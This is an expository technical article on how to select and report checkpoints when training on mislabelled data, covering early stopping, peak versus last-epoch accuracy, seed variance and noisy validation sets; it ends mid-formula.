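# Choosing a training checkpoint without clean validation data: early stopping, last-epoch averages and the comparison of robust training methods

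## Training curves, checkpoints and trusted data

Robust training aims to produce a good model even when some of the training data is mislabelled or poisoned. Such data is common because careful labelling is expensive, so developers often take labels from web searches, crowd workers or the text next to a picture, and some of those labels are wrong. Researchers usually judge a robust training method by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on correctly labelled, unaltered examples from the distribution of interest. Clean accuracy can change a lot within a single training run, so the result depends on which checkpoint the developer keeps.

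A neural network trains in epochs, each one pass over the training data. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at the end of an epoch. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a fairly typical schedule of 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Such a run produces 200 candidate models, from which the researcher has to choose one.

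### Picking a checkpoint when the labels are right

Choosing a checkpoint is routine when the data are good. The developer splits the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser adjusts the weights to fit the training set. The developer compares candidate models on the validation set, which the optimiser does not use, then runs the chosen model once on the test set to estimate how well it will do on new examples. Overfitting begins when more training improves the fit to the training set but makes predictions on new examples worse.

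Early stopping is the standard guard against it. The version that Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, write out as an algorithm goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a patience, say 10 epochs, and set a counter to zero.
2. Train for one epoch and measure accuracy on the validation set.
3. If the accuracy beats the best so far, save the checkpoint and reset the counter. Otherwise add one to the counter.
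4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and go back to the saved checkpoint.

The patience is there because validation accuracy jitters, and one bad epoch is weak evidence that the peak has passed.

Validation examples usually come out of the training set, so holding out more of them can lower test accuracy. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100) with 40% label noise. Early stopping with 5% of the data held out gave 80.3% test accuracy. Holding out 30% gave 77.4%, presumably because the network had fewer examples to learn from.

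### Wrong labels and deliberate poison

Label noise means random errors in the labels, and researchers mostly simulate it in one of three ways. In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and noise rate η, an example keeps its label with probability 1 − η and receives each other label with probability η/(K − 1), in the notation of *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025). At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a cat photo keeps the label "cat" 60% of the time and is labeled "ship" about 4.4% of the time. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) instead draws the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, so a nominal 40% noise rate makes only about 36% of the labels wrong.

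Asymmetric noise replaces labels with ones that are easily confused with them. Li and colleagues relabeled some deer as horses and swapped some cat and dog labels. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies between examples, so a blurred cat is more likely to be labeled "dog" than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues for this model on the grounds that hard or degraded inputs are naturally mislabeled more often. Instance-dependent noise also lowers accuracy more at high rates. At 80% noise, the best test accuracy Yuan and colleagues saw at any epoch was 37.5% for symmetric noise and 20.6% for instance-dependent noise. One likely reason is that, with ten classes, 80% symmetric noise still leaves the true label as the most common one (20%, against about 9% for each other label), while instance-dependent noise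 can make a wrong label more common than the true one for some inputs.

Nobody intends label noise. Poisoning is the work of an attacker who alters training data to get a particular result, and the results attackers want differ:

- Availability poisoning aims to make the trained model bad at its job in general. An attacker might add a faint pixel pattern to every training image, one pattern per class. The network learns to recognise the patterns instead of the objects, and then does badly on ordinary photos.
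- Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen input. An attacker slips a few subtly altered images into the training set so that the model takes one specific photograph of a truck for a frog.
- A backdoor ties the error to a trigger. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit". The trained model reads normal stop signs correctly and misreads any that carry the sticker.

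Targeted poisoning and backdoors don't noticeably change accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an accuracy curve won't reveal them even if the test data is clean. The rise and fall in accuracy described next is an effect of label noise.

### Why clean accuracy rises and then falls

Large networks can fit wrong labels completely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained a standard image network. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

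Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy got high, then fell as the networks fit the noise. They also trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network got many of the same examples right (or wrong) almost every time, as one would expect if it first learns patterns that many examples share. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right.

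Memorisation here means fitting wrong labels on individual examples. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives a workable test, which counts an example as memorised if the network's most frequent prediction for it over the last few epochs matches its label in the dataset.

Networks learn the correct labels before they fit the wrong ones because of how cross-entropy, the usual loss, works. Each example pushes the network's output in proportion to y − p, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 at the given label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose 100 cat photos include 60 labelled "cat" and 40 with labels scattered over the other nine classes, and that the network at first treats all cats alike. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so each correctly labelled photo pushes "cat" up with strength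 0.9 and each mislabelled one pushes it down with strength 0.1. The total is 54 up against 4 down, so the network quickly learns to predict "cat" for all 100 photos, including the 40 mislabelled ones.

The shared push falls to zero when the probability of "cat" reaches 0.6, because the 60 correctly labelled photos then push it up by 0.4 each and the 40 mislabelled ones push it down by 0.6 each. "Cat" is still the top answer for every photo. But each mislabelled photo now pushes harder than each correctly labelled one, and the network can only lower the loss further by using details peculiar to single photos. It starts to tell the cat labelled "ship" from its neighbours by an incidental detail of the background. Clean accuracy drops because new cat photos share some of those details.

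Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved a version of this for a linear classifier separating two high-dimensional clouds of points, so the effect is not specific to deep networks. They also observed it in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong labels. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) reports a matching pattern in the gradients of deep networks, where correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates and their dominance fades around the point where test error is lowest. Yuan and colleagues found that after test accuracy peaked, the network could no longer stably predict more than half of the correctly labelled training images.

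How soon test accuracy falls depends on the type of label noise. Song and colleagues found that the network memorised pair noise, in which each class flips to one specific other class, sooner than symmetric noise. This makes sense, since consistent flips form a pattern that the network can learn.

Networks don't learn general patterns before wrong labels in every set-up. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some of the answers wrong, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones in the first epochs. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Both experiments used full-batch training, where every update averages over the whole training set, while image classifiers normally train on small batches (128 images at a time in *DivideMix*). Modular addition also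 has few easy patterns to learn early. The results therefore probably don't overturn the patterns-first account for ordinary image classifiers, where the peak appears repeatedly.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate a network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and no special protection against it. The peak accuracy is set near the 77–82% that Yuan and colleagues got from early-stopped models at this noise level.

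| Epoch | Agreement with the given training labels | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 62% |
| 30 | 53% | 81% |
| 60 | 65% | 73% |
| 120 | 88% | 62% |
| 200 | 99% | 58% |

Training accuracy rises throughout the run, so it does not show that the model gets worse after epoch 30. The model is best at that epoch, even though its predictions differ from almost half of the training labels, because most of the labels it fails to match are wrong. Early stopping with a patience of 10 and a correctly labelled validation set would end the run at about epoch 40 and return the checkpoint from epoch 30. A developer who trains to the end gets a model with 58% clean test accuracy, which is roughly equal to the last-epoch average (the mean clean test accuracy of the final few checkpoints).

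### Three uses of trusted data

Finding epoch 30 required trusted data, which are examples known to be correctly labelled and free of tampering. Researchers use such data to choose the epoch and hyperparameters and to score the final model, but they often don't clearly distinguish these uses.

One of the stopping rules of Song and colleagues uses a small clean validation set to choose the epoch, ending the first phase of training where error on that set is lowest. Validation data can also be used to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the developer fixes before a run, such as the learning rate. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to pick the weight of one term in their loss from four values (0, 25, 50 and 150). Each run lasted 300 epochs, so in principle the method had 1,200 checkpoints to choose among. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy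 Labels* (2020) notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments tune on the benchmark's 10,000 clean samples, which people facing real label noise would not have. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) instead gives every method the same hyperparameters, which needs no clean data but favours whichever method the shared settings happen to suit.

Using clean validation labels for early stopping is easy to conflate with using them for tuning. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) includes a second round of experiments that uses these labels for both. Most methods improved, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better epochs and how much from better settings.

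Scoring comes after all the choices, and the researcher can do it on clean data because she starts from a clean benchmark, corrupts the training labels herself and keeps a clean test set. The problem arises when she also uses the test set to choose the epoch, because the published figure is then peak accuracy, the highest clean test accuracy of any epoch in the run. Liu and colleagues warned that the results they quoted for rival methods were peak accuracies, while they had used a separate validation set for their own. When they scored their strongest variant by peak accuracy too, its result on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise rose from 75.2% to 78.7%.

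Luck explains little of the gap between peak and final accuracy. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so taking the maximum over 200 epochs inflates the figure only slightly. The larger advantage comes from using the test labels to find the peak, which in the illustrative run is 23 points above the final accuracy. Even a small trusted set would be enough to gain most of those points. With 250 images, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is too large to distinguish epoch 30 from epoch 33 but small enough to distinguish epoch 30 from epoch 200.

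A defender, the person who has to train on the suspect data and then use the model, may not have even 250 trusted examples. *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (2020), on detecting faults from mislabelled data, assumes no clean validation data and relies on measurements from the training set. Without trusted data, the defender also can't measure the trained model's true accuracy. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), one classifier scored 46.5% on noisy validation labels and 65.8% on the true labels, while another scored 45.9% and 69.9%. A defender who saw only the noisy scores would have deployed the first classifier, which was worse.

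A defender can sometimes get around label noise by paying an expert to relabel a few hundred images. Relabeling may not be enough against poisoning, because an image with a faint pixel pattern looks normal to the expert, who will confirm its label and leave the pattern in place.

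## What the last-epoch average measures and why it is used

A defender without trusted data still has to keep one checkpoint, and a researcher comparing methods has to decide which checkpoint's accuracy to publish. The usual definition of test accuracy, as in the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), doesn't determine which checkpoint to use, because it applies to a single model. A run of $T$ epochs produces a list of clean test accuracies, $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_T$.

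Researchers mostly turn that list into a single number in one of three ways:

- Peak accuracy is $\max_{1 \le t \le T} a_t$, the highest value in the list.
- The last-epoch average is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T} a_t$, the mean of the final K values. K is often 10.
- Validation-selected accuracy is $a_s$, where s is the epoch that scores best on data the defender has, such as a noisy validation set. The test set plays no part in choosing s.

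*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* uses the third rule in its main experiments. It holds out a small part of the noisy training set and reports clean test accuracy at the epoch that performed best on the held-out part.

Peak accuracy can't be lower than the last-epoch average or the validation-selected accuracy, since it is the maximum of the same list. Either of the other two can be higher. In the illustrative run of the previous section, peak accuracy is 81% and the average of the last ten epochs is about 58.2%. If a noisy validation set selected epoch 60, the validation-selected accuracy would be 73%.

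### An average over ten models

The last-epoch average is the expected accuracy of a checkpoint picked uniformly at random from the last K. The 58.2% is therefore the accuracy a developer would get, on average, if she trained to about the planned end and kept whatever model she had at that point.

The average may not match the accuracy of any of the ten checkpoints. If five of them score 56% and the other five 60%, the published average is 58%. The developer's model is then two points better or worse than that, and she can't tell which without clean data.

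Averaging accuracies is also different from averaging weights, which produces one new network whose accuracy can be higher or lower than that of any of the ten. A third option is to average predictions, for example by having the checkpoints vote on the class. If seven of the ten checkpoints classify a test image correctly, the image adds 0.7 of a correct answer to the last-epoch average, but it would count as one full correct answer under a vote.

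Some published results combine two of these operations. The DivideMix method of Li and colleagues trains two networks and averages their predictions at test time, which improved the classifier. The researchers then averaged its accuracy over the last ten epochs, which only changed how they measured it. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, this last-epoch average was 94.4% using both networks' predictions and 93.7% using only one network's.

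### How the convention developed

In early 2018, "best" and "last" had different meanings than they do now. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that replaces the given labels with the network's predictions during training. The paper reported two accuracies for every method, each a mean over five trials. "Best" was the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, and "last" was the accuracy at the end of training.

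Their tables confirm that "best" was not the peak of the test curve. At 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, their method scored 89.6% for "best" and 89.8% for "last", but the maximum over all epochs can't be lower than the last epoch's score. Ordinary training with cross-entropy scored 85.0% for "best" and 55.3% for "last". The validation labels were evidently correct, because validation accuracy reached 85.5% at a nominal noise rate of 70%, far above what any model could score against labels that were mostly wrong. Their choice of the "best" epoch was therefore fair, but it relied on trusted data.

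Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used the last-epoch average instead. Their method trains two networks. In each mini-batch, each network selects its low-loss examples, which are more likely to have correct labels, and the other network trains on them. Han and colleagues ran every experiment for 200 epochs, repeated it five times, and reported the average test accuracy over the last ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, this average was 48.87% for a standard network and 74.02% for Co-teaching.

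Han and colleagues don't say why they average or why they chose ten epochs. They point to the fall in the standard network's test accuracy and conclude that a good robust method should stop or slow it. A score taken at the end of training measures fairly directly whether a method does this, so that may have been their reason.

Papers also reported the best test result. In 2019, Song and colleagues reported the mean and standard error of the best test errors over three repeats, and described these as common measures of robustness to label noise. A year later, Li and colleagues reported both the best test accuracy across all epochs ("best") and the average over the last ten epochs ("last") in the same table. They also give no reason. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the gap between the two is large for ordinary training (79.4% and 57.9%) and small for DivideMix (94.6% and 94.4%).

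This layout resembles that of Tanaka and colleagues, but "best" now involved the test labels, and "last" covered ten checkpoints instead of one. "Best" kept its older meaning in some results. For Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photos with labels taken from the sellers' text, Li and colleagues copied rival results from the original papers. The 72.16% they list for Tanaka and colleagues' method is the validation-selected "best" figure, not the 72.23% from the end of training.

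Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022) write in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* that papers often present results for the final epochs because, without clean test labels, "there is no way of knowing when to stop training". In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) report all three measures and treat the last-epoch average as a sign of training stability.

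### Arguments for and against reporting the end of the run

The main argument for the average is that it doesn't require test labels to pick an epoch, because the researcher can fix the window before the run starts. It also applies one rule to every method. Validation-selected accuracy depends on the size of the validation set, the noise in its labels and the early-stopping patience, and two papers will rarely agree on all three. Averaging the last ten epochs leaves less room for such differences. Averaging also reduces random fluctuation at least a little, so the result depends less on whether the final epoch happened to be good or bad.

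Capstick and colleagues accept that the peak is often unknowable but still prefer to report it. Their method reduces how much a network learns from data sources that look unreliable. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after splitting the data into ten sources and corrupting five. They scored a prediction as correct if the true class was among the five classes the network ranked highest.

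| | Standard training | Method of Capstick and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy | 68.05% | 70.61% | 2.56 points |
| Average over the last 10 epochs | 42.96% | 66.26% | 23.30 points |

Both rows come from the same kind of run, 90 epochs long and repeated five times. Capstick and colleagues chose the peak for their other experiments to be fair to standard training, which has badly overfitted by the end. They also note that accuracy on their noisy validation set peaked at the same epoch as clean test accuracy, so early stopping could have found the best model.

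This objection holds if a defender can locate the peak with noisy data, because then nobody would deploy the 42.96% model, and a 23-point advantage over it is little help in choosing a method. If she can't locate the peak, she can't obtain the 68.05%, and the average is the better forecast. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the defender can find out during training, which neither number measures.

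The "one rule" argument also has a weakness, because the rule fixes the window relative to the end of training, and researchers choose when training ends. Han and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and Li and colleagues for 300. In the illustrative run, stopping at epoch 60 instead of 200 would raise the average by more than 15 points with no change to the method. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. Tanaka and colleagues trained the same network on noisy labels for 120 epochs at two learning rates. At 0.02, test accuracy was high early on and then declined, while at 0.2 it stayed high to the end. A comparison of last-epoch averages is therefore only as fair as the training schedules used, and a researcher who sets T after looking at the test curves brings back the problem that the average was meant to avoid.

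### How much luck inflates the peak

Suppose a method's accuracy levels off at μ with no real peak, and each epoch's score differs from μ by an independent, normally distributed fluctuation with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the last-epoch average is then μ. Peak accuracy tends to be higher than μ because it is the score from the epoch with the largest upward fluctuation.

The error grows slowly with the number of epochs, from 2.5σ for 100 epochs to 2.9σ for 300. A normal variable lands more than 2.58σ above its mean about once in 200 draws, so a run of 200 epochs should contain roughly one value that high. The expected maximum for that run is slightly higher, about 2.7σ above μ. With σ = 0.4 percentage points, the peak overstates the method's accuracy by about 1.1 points.

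The bias cancels out of a comparison when every method has the same σ and number of epochs, but methods differ in how much they fluctuate. If two methods have the same μ but one has σ = 0.2 and the other σ = 1.0, their peaks over 200 epochs will on average be 0.5 and 2.7 points too high, so the less stable method will appear to win by 2.2 points.

Experiments on random seeds show the same bias. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a mean accuracy of 94.42% on CIFAR-10 for one training set-up. Some seeds scored above 95%, which means over a tenth fewer errors than the mean on that test set. The paper also reports scores for 60,000 networks on two separate parts of the test data. After 64 epochs of training, the network that did best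 on the first part was no better than average on the second.

For ordinary training under label noise, luck accounts for only a small part of the gap, about one of the 21.5 points that Li and colleagues found at 50% noise. For methods whose curves stay flat, luck may account for the entire gap. DivideMix's gap of 0.2 points is about what a flat curve would show if σ were a little under 0.1 points, which is fewer than ten images out of 10,000. A small gap between "best" and "last" is therefore no evidence that a method has a real peak worth stopping at.

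### How much the average damps

If the fluctuations were independent, averaging ten epochs would cut their standard deviation from σ to σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. That assumption is unrealistic because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it. Late in training, the learning rate is usually small and the weights barely change in one epoch, so a checkpoint that classifies some borderline images correctly by chance will probably be followed by one that also classifies them correctly.

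A simple model lets the correlation decay geometrically, so that two epochs that are k apart correlate at ρᵏ. A window of K epochs contains K − k pairs at distance k, which gives the variance of the average as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)\rho^k\right].$$

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the sum is 2.21 and the bracket is 5.43. The variance of the average is therefore 5.43 times what it would be with independent epochs, so averaging the ten epochs is only as precise as averaging 10/5.43 = 1.8 independent ones. The following table gives the results for other correlations. Its last column shows the typical spread among the ten values themselves, which matters for reading error bars.

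| Correlation ρ between neighbouring epochs | Equivalent number of independent epochs | Standard deviation of the ten-epoch average | Typical standard deviation among the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.51σ | 0.91σ |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.74σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.85σ | 0.55σ |

At ρ = 0.8, averaging ten epochs removes only about a quarter of the fluctuation. Reducing it as much as ten independent epochs would requires a window of about 85 epochs, and if accuracy is falling, that window would include much earlier, more accurate models. Correlation also somewhat reduces the bias of the peak, so 2.7σ is the high end for a flat curve of 200 epochs. The values of ρ here are assumptions, and the true value will depend on the learning rate and the method.

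Averaging does not remove the sampling error that comes from the test set. All ten checkpoints are tested on the same 10,000 images, so if those images happen to be slightly easy, all ten scores are slightly high. For an accuracy near 58%, this error is about 0.5 points, whatever the value of K. A steady decline in accuracy within the window also shifts the average slightly. If accuracy falls by 0.05 points per epoch, the ten-epoch average is about 0.2 points above the final checkpoint's accuracy.

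### Spread across epochs and spread across seeds

Papers often report a last-epoch average followed by "±" and a standard deviation, which may be taken over epochs or over runs. The standard deviation over the last ten epochs of one run shows how much the results fluctuated near the end of that run. The standard deviation over several runs with different seeds shows how much the result would change if someone repeated the training, so only this one helps predict whether one method would beat another again.

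One can write the accuracy of run r at epoch t as

$$a_{r,t} = \mu + b_r + e_{r,t},$$

where $b_r$ is an offset shared by every epoch of the run and $e_{r,t}$ is the fluctuation from epoch to epoch. The offset comes from the seed and, in experiments with simulated noise, often from the random draw of which labels to corrupt. It shifts all ten values in the window by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the spread among them. A longer window doesn't reduce it either.

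Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the epoch fluctuations 0.2 points, with ρ = 0.8. The ten values in one run will typically have a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Their average varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, nearly four times as much. With five runs, the standard error of the mean is 0.23 points. A researcher who pooled all 50 values and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.08 points, and could easily mistake a difference of 0.3 points for a real one.

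Seed effects of this size do occur. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that, across 500 seeds of one small network on CIFAR-10, final accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports pairs of seeds whose accuracies differ by more than a percentage point even after long training. The experiment with two parts of the test data suggests that many of these differences may reflect which test images a network happens to get right rather than a lasting difference in quality. They still affect published comparisons, because researchers usually evaluate the methods on the same single test set.

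*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. To measure the variance between training runs, its experiments changed only the seed and kept the data, settings and benchmark fixed. This variance was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is the only variance that many papers account for.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence, in *Signal and Noise*, that the spread across epochs might substitute for the spread across training runs. They trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, ten differing in initial weights and ten in data order, and compared the spread across these runs with the spread over the final checkpoints of a run. The two spreads were closely correlated across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the final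 checkpoints to measure a benchmark's noise, since this needs no extra training. They also found that averaging scores over checkpoints made small models better predictors of how large ones would rank.

A high R² means that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also have more seed noise, but R² could be 1 even if the seed noise were three times as large as the checkpoint noise on every benchmark. Heineman and colleagues compared benchmarks, while a study of robust training compares methods on one benchmark. A method that freezes the network late in training would show almost no spread across epochs but could still vary a lot between seeds.

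It isn't always clear which spread a published error bar shows. Capstick and colleagues describe theirs as a standard deviation over the last ten epochs, repeated five times, which could mean the spread across epochs, across repeats, or both. Han and colleagues say that the shading in their figures is a standard deviation, but they don't explain the "±" in their tables. Some settings appear twice in their results, which gives a clue. On MNIST's handwritten digits with 20% symmetric noise, Co-teaching scores 97.25 ± 0.03% in the main comparison and 96.97 ± 0.07% in a later test of the method's settings, although the two configurations appear to be identical. At 50% noise, the two scores are 91.32 ± 0.06% and 91.55 ± 0.08%.

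If the "±" were a standard deviation over five seeds, two such means would typically differ by 0.03 to 0.05 points, but two of the pairs differ by 0.28 and 0.23. A third pair, for 45% pair noise, does agree. The most likely explanation is that the "±" mostly reflects the spread over epochs, although the two sets of runs may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. Either way, a reader who expected a repeat of the experiment to land within ±0.03 would have been wrong by a factor of about nine. It would be clearer to average over the window within each run, then report the standard deviation of those averages across runs.

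## Choosing an epoch with mislabelled validation data

The last-epoch average needs no validation data, but a defender who keeps a late checkpoint may get a model far less accurate than the best one. She can often do better by holding out some of her noisy examples and keeping the checkpoint that matches their labels most often, which Toner and Storkey call noisy early stopping. These scores understate the checkpoints' accuracy. In the illustrative run with 40% label noise, even a perfect model would match only 60% of the held-out labels, and the checkpoint from epoch 30 matches about 49%. But to choose an epoch, she only needs the scores to rank the checkpoints correctly.

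### Why symmetric noise keeps the order

Take c classes and symmetric noise at rate η. A correct prediction matches the noisy label if the noise left that label alone, which has probability 1 − η. A wrong prediction matches only if the noise happened to replace the true label with the class that the model predicted, which has probability η/(c − 1). A model with clean error R therefore has a noisy accuracy of (1 − R)(1 − η) + Rη/(c − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the noisy error:

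$$R_{\text{noisy}} = R\left(1 - \frac{c\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta.$$

Toner and Storkey checked this relation by training a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. The clean and noisy accuracies at each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

The bracket is the slope of that line, and it is the same for every checkpoint. When it is positive, a lower clean error means a lower noisy error, so the best checkpoint on noisy data is also the best on clean data. The slope is positive while η is below (c − 1)/c, or 90% for ten classes. At exactly 90%, all ten labels are equally likely for any image, so the noisy error doesn't depend on the clean error. Above 90%, the true label is the least likely one, and checkpoints with a lower clean error have a higher noisy error.

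The formula holds for accuracy but not for cross-entropy loss, which many developers monitor instead. A checkpoint that makes confident, correct predictions has a low loss on clean data but a very high loss on each mislabelled example, so its loss on the noisy validation set can be higher than that of a less accurate, less confident checkpoint.

### How many noisy examples it takes

With c = 10 and η = 0.4, the slope is 0.556, so two checkpoints that differ by 2 points in clean accuracy differ by only 1.1 points in noisy accuracy. If the defender holds out 5,000 examples, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 0.7 points. If she scored the two checkpoints on separate sets of 5,000, the difference would have a standard error of 1.0 points, and the worse checkpoint would score higher about 13% of the time.

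She will normally score both on the same examples, which is much more precise. An example whose label both checkpoints match, or both miss, changes the two scores equally, so only examples that one matches and the other misses affect the difference. Suppose the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of images, with the better one right on 6% and the other right on 4%. The table shows how reliably she can rank them with 5,000 shared examples.

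| Noise rate | Slope | Expected gap in noisy accuracy | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.0 points | 0.45 points | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.36 points | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.67 points | 0.31 points | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.22 points | 0.24 points | 18% |

At 80% noise, the defender would need nearly 28,000 held-out examples, over half of CIFAR-10's training set, to rank the two checkpoints as reliably as with 5,000 at 60% noise.

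Toner and Storkey list the reuse of one validation set as a limitation because it correlates the errors in different epochs' scores. For ranking checkpoints, this correlation mostly helps, because the shared error cancels when scores are compared. A small validation set is still a problem, since the luck that inflates peak accuracy also affects a choice among 200 noisy scores. The loss in accuracy is usually small, though, because the checkpoints that reach the top by luck are mostly nearly as good as the best one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) isolates the value of extra validation data for fine-tuned models by changing only the number of validation examples and keeping the run, its checkpoints and the test items fixed.

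### Noise that makes some mistakes cheap

Real label errors are rarely symmetric, so Toner and Storkey use a weaker condition, class-preserving noise, under which the noise doesn't change the most likely label for any input. For example, the noise is class-preserving if annotators call 40% of wolves "dog", but not if they call 60% of them "dog".

A calculation by Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, makes it easier to see what this condition does and doesn't provide. They assume that the true label is determined by the input and that the chance of each labelling error depends only on the true class. Write T(i, j) for the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. Every time a model calls an example of class i "j", its expected number of matches with the noisy labels falls by

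$$T(i,i) - T(i,j).$$

Under symmetric noise, every mistake lowers the expected number of matches with the noisy labels by the same amount, which is the slope in the earlier formula. Under other noise, some mistakes lower it more than others. For example, 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 relabels 40% of cats as dogs but leaves frogs unchanged. Classifying a cat as a dog therefore lowers the expected number of matches by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while classifying a frog as a ship lowers it by 1.

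Under class-preserving noise, every type of misclassification carries a positive penalty in noisy accuracy. A perfect classifier therefore gets the highest noisy accuracy, which is 1 minus the overall noise rate. This is the first half of Chen and colleagues' main theorem. The second half is that a model's clean error is at most its shortfall from this maximum divided by the smallest penalty, so a model whose noisy accuracy approaches the maximum must also approach perfect clean accuracy.

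The theorem is less help in choosing between imperfect checkpoints. On the asymmetric CIFAR-10 labels, a 5-point shortfall in noisy accuracy is compatible with a clean error of 5% if each point of clean error lowers noisy accuracy by a full point, and 25% if it lowers it by 0.2 points. Toner and Storkey give an example with three classes, in which the noisy label is the true class 60% of the time, a second class 35% of the time and a third class 5% of the time. Two classifiers are each right on 60% of inputs. The one that always predicts the second class when it is wrong gets 50% noisy accuracy, and the one that always predicts the third gets 38%. A classifier that was right on 70% of inputs but predicted the third class on the rest would get 43.5%, so the defender would reject it for the classifier with 50% noisy accuracy, which is right on 10 points fewer inputs.

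Toner and Storkey summarise their theory in five facts about when the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error:

1. It always does if the noise is symmetric, class-preserving and uniform, meaning that the noise rate doesn't vary between inputs. This follows from the formula.
2. No other kind of noise guarantees it for every dataset and every set of models.
3. Under any class-preserving noise, it does if the set contains a Bayes-optimal model, which is one that no classifier could beat on clean data. Ordinary training rarely produces one.
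4. If the noise is symmetric but its rate varies between inputs, it does as long as each model's accuracy is uncorrelated with the noise rate.
5. If the noise is uniform but asymmetric, the chosen checkpoint's clean error can exceed the lowest one by no more than a certain bound.

The proof of the second fact starts with a dataset in which every input is the same picture and only the labels vary. A classifier then predicts one class for every input, and its accuracy is that class's share of the labels. The noise therefore preserves the ranking of classifiers only if it preserves the ranking of the classes' shares, including ties. Suppose the true label is always "cat". All the other classes tie at zero and must still tie after the noise, so every wrong label for a cat must be equally likely. If all classes are instead equally common, they must stay equally common, so cats must have the same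 noise rate as every other class. The noise must therefore be symmetric for that picture.

The noise rate must also be the same for every image, or noisy accuracy can rank checkpoints in the wrong order. Suppose half the images have 10% symmetric noise and the other half 70%. A checkpoint that is right on 90% of the less noisy half and 70% of the noisier half has a clean accuracy of 80% and a noisy accuracy of 52%. One that is right on 80% and 84% has a higher clean accuracy, 82%, but a noisy accuracy of only 49%, because its gains are on the noisier half, where a correct prediction is less likely to match the label.

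The bound in the fifth fact is

$$\left(R_{\text{noisy}} - \eta\right)\left(\frac{1}{1-\eta-\eta_{\max}} - \frac{1}{1-\eta-\eta_{\min}}\right),$$

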